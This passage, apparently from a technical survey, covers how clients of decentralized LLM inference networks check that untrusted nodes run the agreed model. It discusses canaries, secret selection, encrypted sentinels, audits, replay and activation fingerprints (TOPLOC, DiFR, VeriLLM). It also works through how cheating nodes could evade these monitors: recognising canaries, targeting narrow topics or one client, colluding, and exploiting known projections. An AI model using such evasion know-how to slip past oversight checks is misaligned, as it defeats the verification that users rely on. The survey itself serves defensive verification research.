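The client should count failures only among a fixed number of recent canaries. Over 10,000 canaries, an honest node will fail about ten, so a lifetime limit of five would exclude almost every honest node that stayed long enough.

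The client can also update its estimate of a node's honesty after every canary. A node with q = 1% fails about 1.1% of canaries, including false alarms, compared with 0.1% for an honest node. Each failure multiplies the odds that the node is dishonest by 11, while each pass lowers them by about 1%, so it takes around 240 passes to cancel out one failure. Suppose the client starts by assuming that one node in twenty cheats at this rate and the rest are honest. If a node then fails two of its first 299 canaries, the probability that it is cheating is still only about 24%. Sarmenta's "credibility-based fault-tolerance" also uses probability estimates, to combine spot checks with voting.

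These calculations assume that false alarms are independent, but they may not be for an honest node with an unusual GPU. Before imposing a penalty, the client should rerun the failed canaries on a trusted machine with the same type of GPU, if it can find one. Lin and Zhang's protocol lets an audit's judge abstain when it cannot resolve a difference, and provides for appeals and human review.

Sending a few more canaries straight after a failure is a weak test of whether the node is honest. A node that cheats on 1% of requests has a 90% chance of passing ten more, so a client that cleared nodes for passing them would clear most of those that cheat at this rate.

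A client can respond to failed canaries in ways that do little harm if the node turns out to be honest. It can stop sending the node real requests and send only canaries, so the node loses some income but stays in the network. Petals clients already ban servers that fail to respond and find a replacement, and a client could do the same after repeated canary failures. Lin and Zhang's penalties start with quarantine and end with the loss of unpaid earnings.

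### How much tampering gets through first

A client also needs to know how many real answers a dishonest node will alter before its first failed canary. Each time the node tampers with a request, there is a probability c that the request is a canary and a probability 1 − c that it is real. The tampering leads to a catch with probability cd, so the node tampers 1/(cd) times on average, counting the time it is caught. A fraction 1 − c of these cases involve real requests, which gives an expected number of

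(1 − c) / (cd).

With c = 2% and d = 1, this is 0.98 / 0.02 = 49. The tampering rate q doesn't appear in the formula, so tampering less often delays detection but doesn't reduce the average number of real answers altered. A node that tampers with every request is caught after an average of 50 requests, including canaries, and one that tampers with 1% is caught after an average of 5,000, but both alter an average of 49 real answers.

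The client can reduce this number by sending more canaries. A canary share of 10% reduces it to 9, and a share of 50% reduces it to 1 but doubles the work. With the original 2% share, a detection rate of 84% raises the number to 58. Waiting for three failures triples the original number to 147, or more if old failures expire. The actual number varies a lot around the average. With a 2% share, a perfect check and a ban after one failure, about one dishonest node in twenty will still alter at least 148 real answers before it is caught.

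A client with a large batch of work can do better by waiting until the batch is finished and then discarding every answer from a node that failed a canary. Suppose one node handles 10,000 requests, 200 of them canaries, and the check is perfect. If the node tampers often, it will almost certainly fail a canary and have all its answers discarded, while if it tampers very rarely, it does little damage. It does the most damage by tampering with about 0.5% of requests. It then alters about 49 real answers and has a 37% chance of passing every canary, so an average of 18 altered answers survive. Doubling both the requests and the canaries halves the most damaging tampering rate, and the average is still 18, now out of twice as many answers. This matches the inverse relationship between error rate and amount of work in Sarmenta's analysis. Waiting for the whole batch doesn't help someone chatting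 with a model, because they read each answer as it arrives.

### What canaries cannot establish

If a node passes 299 canaries and the check is perfect, the client can be 95% confident that the node tampers with less than about 1% of requests like those canaries. This doesn't guarantee that any particular real answer wasn't tampered with, because the client never compared that answer's activations with a reference. The tampering rate can also be higher for a whole pipeline. If five nodes each independently tamper with just under 1% of requests, together they will alter nearly 5% of requests.

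Suppose a node handles 10,000 requests, 2% of which are canaries it cannot recognise, and tampers with only one. It has a 98% chance of altering a real answer and never being caught. The detection formula, with q = 1/10,000 and k = 200, also gives a detection chance of about 2%. Testing the node for longer afterwards doesn't help, because it computes everything else correctly. The only way to improve the odds is to raise the canary share, and a 50% chance of detection would require half of all requests to be canaries. A saboteur who wants to change one answer about where to send a payment might accept a 2% risk, especially if the only penalty is a ban and a new identity is free.

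To catch the saboteur who tampers only with requests about one drug, the client needs canaries that mention the drug. Suppose one real request in a thousand mentions it and the node alters all of these. If canaries mention the drug equally often, q is 0.1% and the client needs 2,995 canaries for a 95% chance of detection. If the canaries are all general-knowledge questions that never mention the drug, the node will pass every one while altering every real answer about the drug. The average of 49 altered answers doesn't apply in that case, because it holds only if the node is as likely to tamper with a canary as with a real request.

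A client that guessed the subject could catch this node with a single canary about the drug, if the check was sensitive enough. But there are far too many possible subjects to test, and the trigger could be narrower, such as questions about the drug's dosage in one language. Basing canaries on the client's own past requests is more practical, because sensitive subjects then come up about as often as they do in real use. This restores the average of 49, but if the subject is rare, the node could still alter every answer the client ever receives about it.

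A node could also target a particular client. If it tampers with only one company's requests, it will pass all the canaries that other users and shared validators send, and their pooled results will make it look trustworthy. To have any chance of catching it, the company has to send its own canaries from the same account as its real requests.

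## Why only the choice of canaries needs to be secret

A canary is useful only if the node cannot tell it from a real request. The client can publish its whole procedure, including the code, the tolerances and the way it writes canaries, as long as nobody can work out which requests are canaries. Kerckhoffs argued in the nineteenth century that a cipher's security should not depend on keeping its design secret, and most of his argument applies here too.

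### Kerckhoffs's principle

In January 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could share indefinitely. The second is that the system must not need to be secret, so that it does no harm if the enemy captures it. This applies to the tables, code dictionaries and devices, but not to the key. He argued that even if the clerks are honest, a secret held by too many people is at risk whenever one of them goes into battle. He thought this was reason enough for the French army to drop the code dictionary it was using.

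The third requirement is that correspondents can change the key whenever they like. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to a new edition, Gantmann and Akhawe argue that people often forget this part. It matters because after a loss, agreeing on a new key word is much easier for an army than printing and distributing a new code dictionary. Kerckhoffs thought commanders on a long campaign would rarely manage to change keys, and called the ability to do so a deceptive advantage.

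The mathematician Claude Shannon later stated the second requirement more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system," as quoted in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a Tel Aviv University page.

### The same argument for canaries

The argument for canaries has three premises:

1. Node operators will learn the client's code, tolerances and procedure.
2. The check should therefore depend on a secret that is small, random and cheap to replace.
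3. The choice of which requests are canaries is a secret of this kind.

If these hold, the client can publish everything else.

Operators will learn the code because the client software runs on every user's machine. In Petals, one machine can be a server, a client or both, so an operator can install the client, read the part that sends canaries and watch it run. Tolerances are also hard to hide. An operator can measure how much honest GPUs differ, or join under throwaway identities and cheat by increasing amounts until clients stop using its machines.

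Relying on a secret method for writing canaries would be unwise. If all canaries were geography questions, for example, one leak of that fact would compromise every canary on the network until the developers devised another method and users updated their software.

A random choice is much easier to replace. For each request, the client draws a random number between 0 and 1 and sends a canary if the number is below 0.02. Knowing the code doesn't help an operator predict the next draw, and someone who stole today's list of canaries would learn nothing about tomorrow's. But the numbers must be unpredictable. If the client seeded its random-number generator with the current time, an operator who had read the code could reproduce the draws.

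If the procedure is published, the owner of an unusual GPU can run the check at home before joining and find out whether honest work passes. A node that fails a canary can recompute it and contest the result. Clients that follow the same procedure can pool their results. Outsiders can also look for flaws. Kerckhoffs supported teaching codebreaking openly in military schools for a similar reason, because officers who had learned it would avoid the blunders that give keys away. Lin and Zhang propose publishing an "audit contract" for each model that states the eligible hardware, decoding settings, comparison method and appeal steps.

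Publishing the tolerance lets a node choose a shortcut that stays just inside it. But a determined operator could find the tolerance anyway, so the client should estimate its detection rate using the shortcuts such an operator would choose.

### If a node can recognise some canaries

The argument also assumes that canaries look like real requests, which isn't in the list of premises. A cipher key doesn't have to resemble anything else. Kerckhoffs distinguished ciphers from steganography, which hides the existence of a secret message, and Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) treats "concealment systems", such as invisible ink, as a separate type. Canaries are more like invisible ink than a cipher. Even a client that chooses them perfectly at random learns nothing if the node can recognize them.

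Suppose that a node recognises a canary with probability r and mistakes a real request for a canary with probability s. It computes everything that it takes for a canary honestly and tampers with the rest. Out of 10,000 requests with a canary share of 2%, 9,800 are real and 200 are canaries. If r is 60% and s is 2%, the node tampers with 98% of the real requests, or 9,604, and 40% of the canaries, or 80. It therefore alters about 120 real answers for every canary that it tampers with. In general, the expected number of real answers that it alters before a canary exposes it is

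(1 − c)(1 − s) / (c(1 − r)d).

This is the earlier formula, (1 − c)/(cd), multiplied by (1 − s)/(1 − r). With c = 2% and d = 1, it gives:

| Canaries recognised (r) | Real requests mistaken for canaries (s) | Real answers altered before a catch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 49 |
| 60% | 2% | about 120 |
| 90% | 2% | about 480 |
| 99% | 2% | about 4,800 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 4,900 |

When r equals s, the node is only guessing. That merely lowers its tampering rate, so the average stays at 49.

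The very cautious node in the last row treats nine out of ten real requests as possible canaries and tampers only with the rest, yet it alters slightly more real answers than the node in the row above. A client testing its disguise should therefore look for any group of requests that is common among real ones and rare among canaries, rather than measure a classifier's overall accuracy. The saboteur interested in one drug is the extreme case, because r is 100% if no canary mentions the drug.

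More canaries can make up for a slightly flawed disguise but not for a bad one. To bring the average back to 49, the client would have to make 4.8% of all requests canaries when r is 60%, and two-thirds when r is 99%.

### Repeated canaries and nodes that compare notes

A client has to send each canary to the node it is testing, so every use exposes the canary, whereas an army can encrypt many messages with one key without sending the key to the enemy. This exposure does no harm if the client never reuses the canary, because the secret only has to last until the node has answered.

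Reusing canaries is risky because a node that has identified one can pass it every time it returns. Kerckhoffs made a similar point about keys, noting that once the enemy has deciphered one message, it can immediately read every later message that uses the same key. Reuse also makes canaries easy to identify. Users sometimes send the same prompt twice, but if the client samples tokens at random, the two answers soon diverge. A prompt that arrives twice with the same 200-token continuation is therefore almost certainly a canary. A node in the middle of the pipeline receives arrays instead of text, but it can look for arrays that match to within rounding.

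Suppose the client picks each canary at random from a bank of 1,000 texts. After a node has seen k canaries, the chance that the next one is a repeat is 1 − 0.999ᵏ, which is 26% after 300 canaries, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. If real requests never repeat, a node that recognises 95% of canaries alters nearly 1,000 real answers on average before the client catches it, compared with 49 for a node that recognises none.

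Nodes can learn to recognise most canaries sooner by sharing records. A node that has seen only 150 canaries recognises about 14% of the ones it receives next. If twenty such nodes combine their records, they have seen 3,000 between them and recognise about 95%.

Using each canary only once solves both problems, because a text that no node has seen can't be in any record. Reusing canaries saves little computation, since with a 2% canary share the trusted machine does only about 2% as much work as the network. Kerckhoffs's doubts about commanders changing keys also apply to users here, so the software should replace used canaries automatically.

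Clients that cooperate should share the results of their canary checks, but not the canary texts. Like the army's code dictionary, a bank of canaries on a thousand users' machines is hard to keep secret because so many people have copies. Any node operator can get one by joining as a user.

Operators can still collect used canaries and train a classifier to recognise new ones if clients publish the canaries as evidence, or if a node works out which request led to its ban. This succeeds only if the canaries differ from real requests in some consistent way. The client can check for such differences by training its own classifier before sending the canaries, although it has fewer real requests to compare them with than a large group of nodes would have.

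### Content that gives canaries away

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports an exploratory test on chat sessions. A secret key hid which sessions contained a canary question, but simple rules still identified many of the questions because they were short and factual.

The best source of convincing canaries is the client's own work. A client with 10,000 documents to summarise can pick 200 at random, have its trusted machine summarise those first, and then send all 10,000 to the network. Because the 200 were picked at random, no feature of the documents can distinguish them from the rest. Generating the summaries takes the trusted machine longer than a single pass over finished text, and the method doesn't suit someone waiting for a reply in a chat. That person can use old requests, but has to change them enough that nodes don't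 recognise them.

The continuation can reveal a canary even when the prompt looks exactly like a real one. The last node can use the public output table to calculate how likely each next token is. Qu and colleagues showed that activations reveal much of the text, so the node can often tell which token the client took. If a person or a different model wrote the continuation, it will contain tokens that the agreed model would almost never choose. The client should therefore use continuations that the agreed model generated with the same sampling settings as the client's real requests.

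With greedy decoding, the last node can also test whether a request is a canary. It waits until two tokens are nearly tied, then changes its activation by less than the tolerance so that the second token becomes the more likely one. The client continues a real request with this token but continues a canary with the token it had prepared, so the node can recognize the canary and behave honestly for the rest of the request. Random sampling protects against this test because the client might have drawn either token anyway. If the client needs greedy decoding, it can end the canary at the mismatch, as if the user had stopped the answer.

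### Senders and timing

Borzunov and colleagues suggested that validators in Petals regularly test every server and award its owner points to spend on faster service. The validators would ban servers that returned wrong outputs and possibly take back their owners' points. The tests would have to resemble users' requests, so that a server could not return correct outputs only to the validators. Borzunov and colleagues accepted that users might still receive some wrong outputs before a validator caught the server.

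A few validators that visit every server are easy to notice, however carefully worded their requests are. Operators could share a list of the validators' addresses and keys. They could also spot validators by their routing. An ordinary Petals client measures its delay to each server and picks the chain with the shortest total time, so it rarely uses a slow server on another continent, but a validator has to use that server to test it.

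These clues disappear if ordinary clients send the canaries themselves, from the same address and with the same key as their real requests, to nodes they would have chosen anyway. Slow nodes would then receive few canaries, but they would also handle few real requests. Alternatively, a gateway that passes all jobs to the workers, as in Lin and Zhang's design, could mix in canaries without the network address revealing them. Users would have to trust the gateway to keep the choice of canaries secret.

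A client that tests a single stage has to match the timing of ordinary use. In Petals' fourteen-server trial, a token took about 1.2 seconds to go through the whole chain, so a node waited about that long between inputs. A client with saved activations could send the next input as soon as it received the reply, but this could reveal the test. It has to wait as long as the other nodes would normally take, with some variation. It also has to imitate the pauses between a user's messages and the hours at which the user is usually active.

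### Hiding a test inside a real prompt

Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, avoid the problem of disguise by encrypting the request. Their method puts a few test tokens, or sentinels, into each real prompt:

1. A trusted party runs the model on many random three-token sequences and publishes the results. These are the logits, the raw scores that the model gives to every possible next token.
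2. The user picks one sequence at random and inserts its three tokens at random positions in the prompt.
3. The user changes the attention mask, which controls which tokens can influence which others, so that the sentinels affect only one another. The answer to the real prompt stays the same.
4. The provider runs the model on the encrypted prompt and mask and returns encrypted logits for every position.
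5. The user decrypts them and compares those of the sentinels with the published values.

This follows Kerckhoffs's principle closely. The test sequences and even their correct answers are public, and the user hides only which sequence is in use and where it is. The encryption is essential because anyone who could read the mask would see which tokens were sentinels. It also prevents the saboteur interested in one drug from telling which prompts mention it.

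The check was very sensitive in tests. Pal and colleagues totaled the absolute differences between the returned and the stored logits. The total was at most 10.9 when they changed the batch size on a GPU, at least 3,499 when they stored the weights at 8 bits, and at least 471 when they fine-tuned the model for one step on one example. They suggest a threshold of 15 to 20. Their honest runs varied only the batch size, so a network with many types of GPU would have to determine its own threshold.

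A provider can pass by computing only the sentinels if it guesses their positions correctly. The chance of this is 1 in 680 for a 14-token prompt and about 1 in 177,000 for a 100-token prompt. A provider that cheats on only a small part of the work is much more likely to pass. Some encryption methods reveal the number of positions but not their contents. If the provider skips one position of a 100-token prompt at random, it avoids all three sentinels 97% of the time. This saves hardly any computation but may spoil the answer.

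A second version of the method is meant to close this gap. The user mixes one of 100 secret noise values into each real token's vector, using a small trained module. A second module identifies the value from the model's output at that position. A provider that skipped a position would have a 1% chance of guessing the value. In a test on a Llama model with a billion parameters, the second module identified the value correctly about 99% of the time, and the noise didn't make the model's predictions worse.

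The user accepts an answer only if every position matches. With 99% accuracy at each position and independent errors, an honest provider would fail on 72% of 128-token prompts. The user could tolerate a few mismatches, but then a provider could skip a few positions.

Most of the added time comes from the encryption, since the sentinels add only three tokens to the prompt. Pal and colleagues timed the second version with SIGMA, which splits the computation between two parties so that neither can read the prompt. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and a 128-token prompt, it took 22 seconds to produce one token and 38 minutes to produce 100, compared with 370 seconds and about ten hours for zkLLM, which produces cryptographic proofs. The sentinel method therefore makes sense mainly for users who already encrypt their prompts for privacy, and it would be too slow for conversation even with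 a fairly small model.

It also requires trusting whoever prepares the published logits and trains the modules. With SIGMA, the two parties must not collude, because together they could read the prompt and find the sentinels. This is a strong assumption in a network where one person can run many nodes.

### A secret inside the check

*SVIP* describes a protocol that uses a secret differently. The provider returns the text together with a processed form of the model's internal activations. The designers train a separate task on these activations so that the result identifies the model, and a secret makes that result harder for a provider to fake. The user can check every real request in under 0.01 seconds, so the protocol doesn't need canaries. It missed fewer than 5% of substitutions and raised false alarms on fewer than 3% of honest requests.

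These error rates are good enough to catch a provider that always runs a cheaper model, since it would probably fail the first check. They aren't good enough to justify banning a node after one failure, because at a false-alarm rate of 3%, an honest node would fail about nine checks in every 300. According to Pal and colleagues, users also have to trust the platform that trains the checking networks and creates the secret. A canary client can make its own random choices, so it doesn't have to trust anyone else with them.

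### Choosing the requests after the answer

If the client decides which requests to check only after the node has answered, it does not need to disguise the checks. Every request is then a real one, and the node cannot tell while answering which ones will be checked.

Lin and Zhang's system works this way. Before a worker starts a job, the gateway signs a description of it, which names a future round of public random numbers. The worker returns its answer, and both sides sign a receipt that includes a hash of the answer, which stops the worker from changing it later. The receipt goes into a public log. Only after the deadline for logging does the random number ρ for that round appear. The system checks the job if

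H(label, H(receipt), ρ) / 2²⁵⁶ < p,

where H is a hash function that produces a 256-bit number, the label is a fixed piece of text and p is the audit rate. Dividing by 2²⁵⁶ gives a number between 0 and 1 that is effectively random, so with p = 2% the system selects about one job in fifty.

Anyone can repeat this calculation for every receipt in the log, so the operator cannot secretly check fewer jobs than it promised or single out a worker it dislikes. A job without a receipt goes to a separate process for aborted or disputed jobs, so a worker cannot escape a check by failing to sign. The choice doesn't have to be secret, but ρ must be impossible to predict or influence. A worker that knew ρ in advance could tell which jobs were safe to cheat on.

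With p = 2% and a perfect check, a dishonest worker alters 50 answers on average, including the one that exposes it. The average for canaries is almost the same, at 49, but the figure of 50 also holds for a worker that tampers only with questions about one drug or requests from one company, because the selection does not depend on content or sender. A worker that alters a single answer has a 98% chance of going undetected.

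Canaries still have some advantages over auditing. The client has the reference activations in advance, so it can detect a failure immediately and switch to another node before sending more real requests. The client also doesn't have to show anyone a private prompt. Lin and Zhang's service keeps the original inputs under restricted access until the challenge period ends, so that an auditor can use them. The auditor then has to rerun the selected job and decide whether any difference in the result comes from rounding or cheating.

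## Running the request again and comparing fingerprints

To check a real request, a client needs another machine to compute a reference, because it has saved references only for canaries. Other untrusted nodes can run the request at the same time, or a checker can rerun it after the answer is finished.

### Giving the same work to several nodes

Suppose the client sends the input for layers 15 to 28 to two nodes that both host those layers. If the activations they return differ by more than the tolerance, at least one is wrong, but the client can't tell which. With a third node, it can accept the majority result. During decoding, the client sends the same tokens to every node hosting those layers.

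A majority vote fails if most of the chosen nodes collude. They can easily discover that they are working on the same request, because their inputs match. If a fraction β of a large network colludes and the client picks three nodes at random, the chance that at least two of them collude is 3β² − 2β³. The table gives the chance of a colluding majority at a single stage:

| Share of nodes that collude | 3 copies | 5 copies | 11 copies |
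|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 7.8% |

When each of five stages runs in three copies, colluders have a majority in at least one stage 13% of the time if they make up 10% of the network, and 70% of the time if they make up 30%. One operator with enough nodes could reach these shares alone.

The client could instead accept a result only if all three nodes agree. Colluders who make up 30% of the network would then get a false result accepted 2.7% of the time. But a single dishonest node could block a request by disagreeing, and at least one of the three would be dishonest 66% of the time.

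A majority can also be wrong when nobody is cheating. If two of three nodes have the same software bug or the same mislabelled weight file, the correct node looks like the outlier. Karvonen and colleagues found such a shared difference when they tested five companies selling access to Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the five used an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence from the reference. A client that compared only those two might have noticed nothing. Choosing nodes with different hardware and software makes shared faults less likely but requires a wider tolerance.

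Gaia, a network whose nodes each run a whole model, compares texts instead of activations. Its validators ask all the nodes in a group the same questions, convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and flag the outliers. This method assumes that most nodes are honest. Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, tested the idea on three models by asking each one 20 factual questions 25 times. They report that the average distance between two models' answers was 32 to 65 times the scatter within one model's answers. However, their formulas add up the distance over 1,536 dimensions but average the scatter per dimension. In the same units, the distance is only about 0.8 to 1.7 times the scatter of single answers, or 4 to 8 times the scatter of a 25-answer average. That is still enough to tell these models apart with repeated questions. The experiment didn't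 include the same model at a lower precision, which would be harder to spot.

Duplication is also expensive, since three copies take three times the computation.

### Why a finished answer takes less work to check

During decoding, a node has to read all its weights from GPU memory for every new token. Fourteen layers of BLOOM occupy about 70 GB. A GPU that reads 2 TB per second needs 35 milliseconds to read them, so a 200-token answer takes at least 7 seconds. The arithmetic takes much less time, so the GPU's processing units are idle for most of the 7 seconds.

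The node can't avoid this, because it doesn't have the next token until the client sends it. A checker that reruns the request later already has every token, so it can process the prompt and answer together in a single pass, as in prefill. As with canaries, this gives the activations for every decoding step. The checker reads the weights once and does the arithmetic for all 300 tokens together, which takes about 0.4 seconds at 50 trillion operations per second.

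The advantage is smaller if the node is busy. A node that decodes 16 requests together reads the weights once per step for all of them, so the reading time per request falls from 7 seconds to about 0.44 seconds. Karvonen and colleagues say that in practice prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding.

In a split model, a checker can test one stage at a time if it has the inputs that stage received. Petals clients already save these inputs. Five checkers can test a five-stage model in parallel, and none of them needs the whole model.

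*FlashProve-Next* notes that replay works only if the checker has the weights and the unencrypted context. Anyone can get the weights of an open model, but an outside checker can learn much of what the user asked, even from a middle stage's activations. A client that wants to keep its prompts private can replay them on its own machine, loading a few layers at a time as it would to prepare canaries.

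### VeriLLM and the 1% figure

VeriLLM combines replay with voting. In the version of January 2026, Wang and colleagues divide the network into groups of nodes that host the same layers. A request then goes through these steps:

1. A scheduler picks one node from each group to do the work and several others to verify it. It uses random numbers that anyone can check afterwards, so it can't secretly favour particular nodes.
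2. The working nodes produce the answer, and the scheduler records every boundary activation.
3. Each verifier receives the recorded inputs for its stage and processes the whole sequence in one pass.
4. The verifiers compare their activations with the recorded ones and vote on whether to accept the result.

Wang and colleagues put the cost of verification at about 1% of the cost of inference. They give this formula, where P is the number of tokens in the prompt and A the number in the answer:

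verification cost / inference cost = P / (P + A) = 0.01.

The formula gives 1% only when the prompt makes up 1% of the text, such as a 20-token prompt with a 1,980-token answer. The paper's own speed test used a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, for which the formula gives 80%. The formula also leaves the answer's tokens out of the verifier's work, although the verifier has to process them too.

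Wang and colleagues' measurements are better evidence. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, inference took 1,278 milliseconds and the verifiers' pass took 33, or 2.6% as long. The verifiers worked in parallel, so their total GPU time may be higher than the 33 milliseconds that elapsed. The researchers also report an average overhead of 0.78%, but this is close to the 0.80% they list for cryptographic operations alone.

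A more realistic formula assumes that decoding takes s times as long per token as prefill. The checker processes P + A tokens at prefill speed, while the node processes P tokens at prefill speed and A at decoding speed. One replay therefore costs

(P + A) / (P + sA)

of the original work, which gives:

| Prompt and answer | s = 4 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 and 128 tokens | 63% | 4.8% |
| 100 and 200 tokens | 33% | 1.5% |
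| 100 and 2,000 tokens | 26% | 1.0% |

The result is never lower than 1/s. A replay can therefore take 1% of the original GPU time only if decoding is at least 100 times slower per token than prefill. That may be true of a powerful GPU handling one request at a time, but not of a busy one. Three verifiers would also use three times as much GPU time as one.

To compare activations, VeriLLM splits each floating-point number into an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. In one honest comparison between an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090, 1,240 of 3,584 numbers matched exactly and only one had a different exponent. When the node secretly ran a 4-bit model, 29 matched exactly and about 600 had different exponents. In wider tests that included honest runs, lower-precision models, and verifiers that skipped their work, VeriLLM's chosen limits caught 99.85%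 of cheating and wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest results. If that error rate applies to each stage independently, about 9% of honest five-stage requests would fail.

Colluders can still dominate a small group of verifiers, so VeriLLM lets a rejected node appeal to a larger group. The node pays for the appeal and gets the money back if it wins. This works as long as most of the network is honest. By Wang and colleagues' formula, 58 verifiers are enough for a 99% chance of a correct verdict if 70% of the network is honest, but 231 are needed if only 60% is. A dishonest node has no reason to appeal if its false result is accepted. Any verifier may also dispute a result, but the paper's example rewards cover only appeals by the node.

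### TOPLOC: keeping the largest numbers

For a 300-token request, the output of one BLOOM stage is 8.6 MB. A hash would be much smaller, but a single rounding difference would change it completely. A fingerprint is also small, but it changes only slightly when the activations change slightly.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) builds a fingerprint from the largest values in the last layer's activations, because rounding affects these least. Small values often come from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which can leave mostly rounding error. In 2,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the exponents of the 128 largest values matched on recomputation 99.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for all 4,096 values.

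The method has these steps:

1. Every 32 new tokens, the node picks the 128 entries with the largest absolute values. It also does this once for the prompt.
2. It finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, with the position of each entry as x and its value as y.
3. It sends the polynomial's 128 coefficients, at two bytes each, and a two-byte number called the modulus, which makes 258 bytes.
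4. The checker reruns the text in one pass and finds its own 128 largest entries.
5. It evaluates the polynomial at the positions of those entries and compares the results with its own values.

The polynomial saves space because the node doesn't have to send the positions of the largest entries. Sending all 128 positions with their values would take 768 bytes. Suppose instead that there are three largest entries, 3, 5 and 15, at positions 1, 2 and 4. The polynomial x² − x + 3 passes through all three points, so the node sends only the coefficients 1, −1 and 3. An honest checker finds its largest entries at the same positions, evaluates the polynomial there and gets 3, 5 and 15 back. If its largest entries were elsewhere, it would get unrelated numbers. TOPLOC uses whole-number arithmetic, which has no rounding errors, and replaces each position with its remainder after division by a modulus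 chosen so that all 128 remainders differ.

For activations in BF16, the checker rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it compares the mantissas, and it also rejects the fingerprint if their mean difference is more than 10 steps or their median difference is more than 8.

Ong and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B on A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs, with different ways of splitting the work between GPUs and three implementations of attention. The table compares the number of mismatched exponents in these honest runs with the number after various changes:

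| What the node ran | Mismatched exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The agreed model, on different hardware or software | at most 28 |
| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| A hidden instruction to avoid talking about poverty | at least 74 |
| A hidden advertisement for a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

The check also caught every node that used BF16 when the agreement specified FP32. None of these tests produced a false alarm or missed a change. However, Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at error statistics from these experiments, so a new type of GPU or a new model could still cause errors. Creating the fingerprint added 0.26 milliseconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, and checking took 81 milliseconds.

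Smaller changes are harder to detect. In preliminary tests, 8-bit and 16-bit inference differed only slightly, and Ong and colleagues think the checker may need the same hardware and attention software as the node to tell them apart. They didn't test compressed keys and values. They expect slight fine-tuning or small prompt changes to be much harder to catch than the changes in the table.

This version of TOPLOC covers only the last layer, so a mismatch doesn't show which of five nodes caused it. A second version addresses this by replaying each stage separately.

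### DiFR: random projections and shared seeds

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", has two variants, one for activations and one for tokens. The activation variant compresses each token's activation to a few numbers by random projection. The node and the checker use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix M, which has k rows at right angles to one another, each of length 1. If a is the node's activation and â is the checker's, the node sends Ma and the checker measures

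‖Ma − Mâ‖.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that such projections approximately preserve relative distances. With 4,096 entries and k = 8, the projected difference is typically about √(8/4,096), or 4.4%, of the full difference. Every entry contributes to the projected difference, whereas TOPLOC uses only the largest entries.

The token variant requires no activations. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. If the client specifies the seed for these random numbers, a checker can reproduce them and see which token it would have chosen itself. Suppose "Paris" scores 5.0 and "Lyon" 4.2, and the seed adds 0.1 to "Paris" and 1.0 to "Lyon". The totals are 5.1 and 5.2, so an honest node should return "Lyon". If it returns "Paris", the checker records a gap of 0.1, which could be due to rounding. A gap of 3 would be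 much more suspicious. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested both variants on three models with 2,000 prompts. The table shows the smallest batch they tried that scored at least 0.99 on the hardest model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. A score of 0.5 is guessing, and 1 is perfect separation at false-alarm rates below 1%.

| Change | Activation variant | Token variant |
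|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 4 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| 8-bit keys and values | 16 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| Wrong sampling seed | not detected | 100 tokens |
| Sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | not detected | not detected with 10,000 tokens |

Karvonen and colleagues' headline figures for 4-bit weights are lower, at 2 and 300 tokens, because they include performance at all false-alarm rates. The token variant needs so many tokens because the 4-bit model's tokens matched the reference 93% of the time, and a matching token provides no direct evidence of a change. The variant detected the wrong temperature within a few thousand tokens when the checker used the same GPU type and software as the node.

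The activation variant also needs less data than TOPLOC. When the node and the checker both used H200 GPUs, it needed 0.28 bytes per token to detect 8-bit keys and values with a score of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 0.56. With an A100 node and an H200 checker, it needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

A client that draws its own tokens, as in Petals, should use the activation variant. The nodes do no sampling that needs checking, and the client already receives activations, which contain much more information than tokens. The client doesn't need to share a sampling seed with the checker, because the checker reruns the tokens that the client drew.

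Such a client should also compute the fingerprints itself, from the activations it receives. If a node made its own fingerprints, it could take them from an honest run and send altered activations to the next node. The client can keep the random matrix secret. A node that knew the matrix could change its activation in any direction that the projection maps to zero, and the fingerprint would stay the same. With 4,096 entries and k = 8, there are 4,088 independent directions of this kind.

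The token variant suits networks that return finished text. In those networks, activation fingerprints can't show that the agreed model chose the words, a limitation that Ong et al. and Karvonen et al. both acknowledge. A node can write the answer with a small model, then run the agreed model over it in a single pass to produce valid fingerprints. A node in a Petals-like pipeline can't do this, because it has to return each activation before the next token is chosen.

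### Running averages in SENTINEL

Replay requires someone to repeat the computation. The method in *SENTINEL* avoids this by comparing activations with a running average of earlier ones. It was built for training, where several machines host each stage and process different batches of text. Trusted verifiers between the stages maintain an average of the form

mₜ = 0.9 mₜ₋₁ + 0.1 hₜ,

where hₜ is the mean activation across the machines at that stage in step t. The verifiers measure how far each machine's activations are from this average in four different ways, and flag a machine if any of the distances is unusual compared with recent ones. Five mild violations lead to a ban, and a very large one does so immediately.

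In tests on a 600-million-parameter Llama model with 128 machines, the method caught every machine that sent zeros or random numbers in place of activations, usually within about seven steps. It was much weaker against machines that added random noise to otherwise correct activations, catching 92% of them in the main test, 26% in a larger network and none with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The method assumes that fewer than half the machines at each stage are dishonest, and that every machine is honest during a warm-up period, which lasted 1,000 steps in these tests.

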